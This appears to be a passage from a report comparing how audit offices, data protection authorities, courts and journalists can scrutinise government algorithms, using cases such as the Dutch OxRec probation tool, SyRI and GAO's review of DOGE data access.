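| European data protection authority | Strong where personal data is involved | Strong on privacy law | High | Can order a body to stop using data |
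| AI institute | Often depends on developers' cooperation | Strong on advanced models | Often part of the government | Usually none |
| Court | Can order the parties to produce evidence | Relies on experts | High | Can rule a system unlawful |
| Journalists | Public records, leaks and outside tests | Varies | Independent of government | None |

An audit office's legal powers can be weaker in practice than in law. GAO reviewed the data safeguards at six agencies that had given access to DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* that agencies withheld records and two challenged GAO's authority to investigate. GAO couldn't establish the full extent of DOGE's access or whether the agencies had followed security rules.

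Some powers also depend on whether a system counts as AI. The Dutch inspectorate considers OxRec a high-risk AI system under the EU's AI Act, but the probation service argued that it isn't AI because it doesn't keep learning. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, by Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, uses the case to explore where traditional statistics ends and AI begins. An audit office can examine a public programme whether or not its software counts as AI.

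Courts have the strongest remedy, as the Dutch government's loss in the SyRI case showed. But a court acts only if someone sues, and people rarely know that an algorithm affected them. Journalists and campaigners can help people find out, as a legal charity did when it obtained the first fairness analysis of the Universal Credit model.

Outsiders may notice a problem years before an official body does. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that OxRec's use of a neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling. The probation service concluded there was no discrimination and, according to the inspectorate, took no steps to measure or prevent it over the next five years. Van Dijck could read the published formula but had no power to inspect the software, where the swapped formulas had already been in use for two years. An audit office that followed up such warnings and recalculated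 a few scores could have found both problems much sooner.
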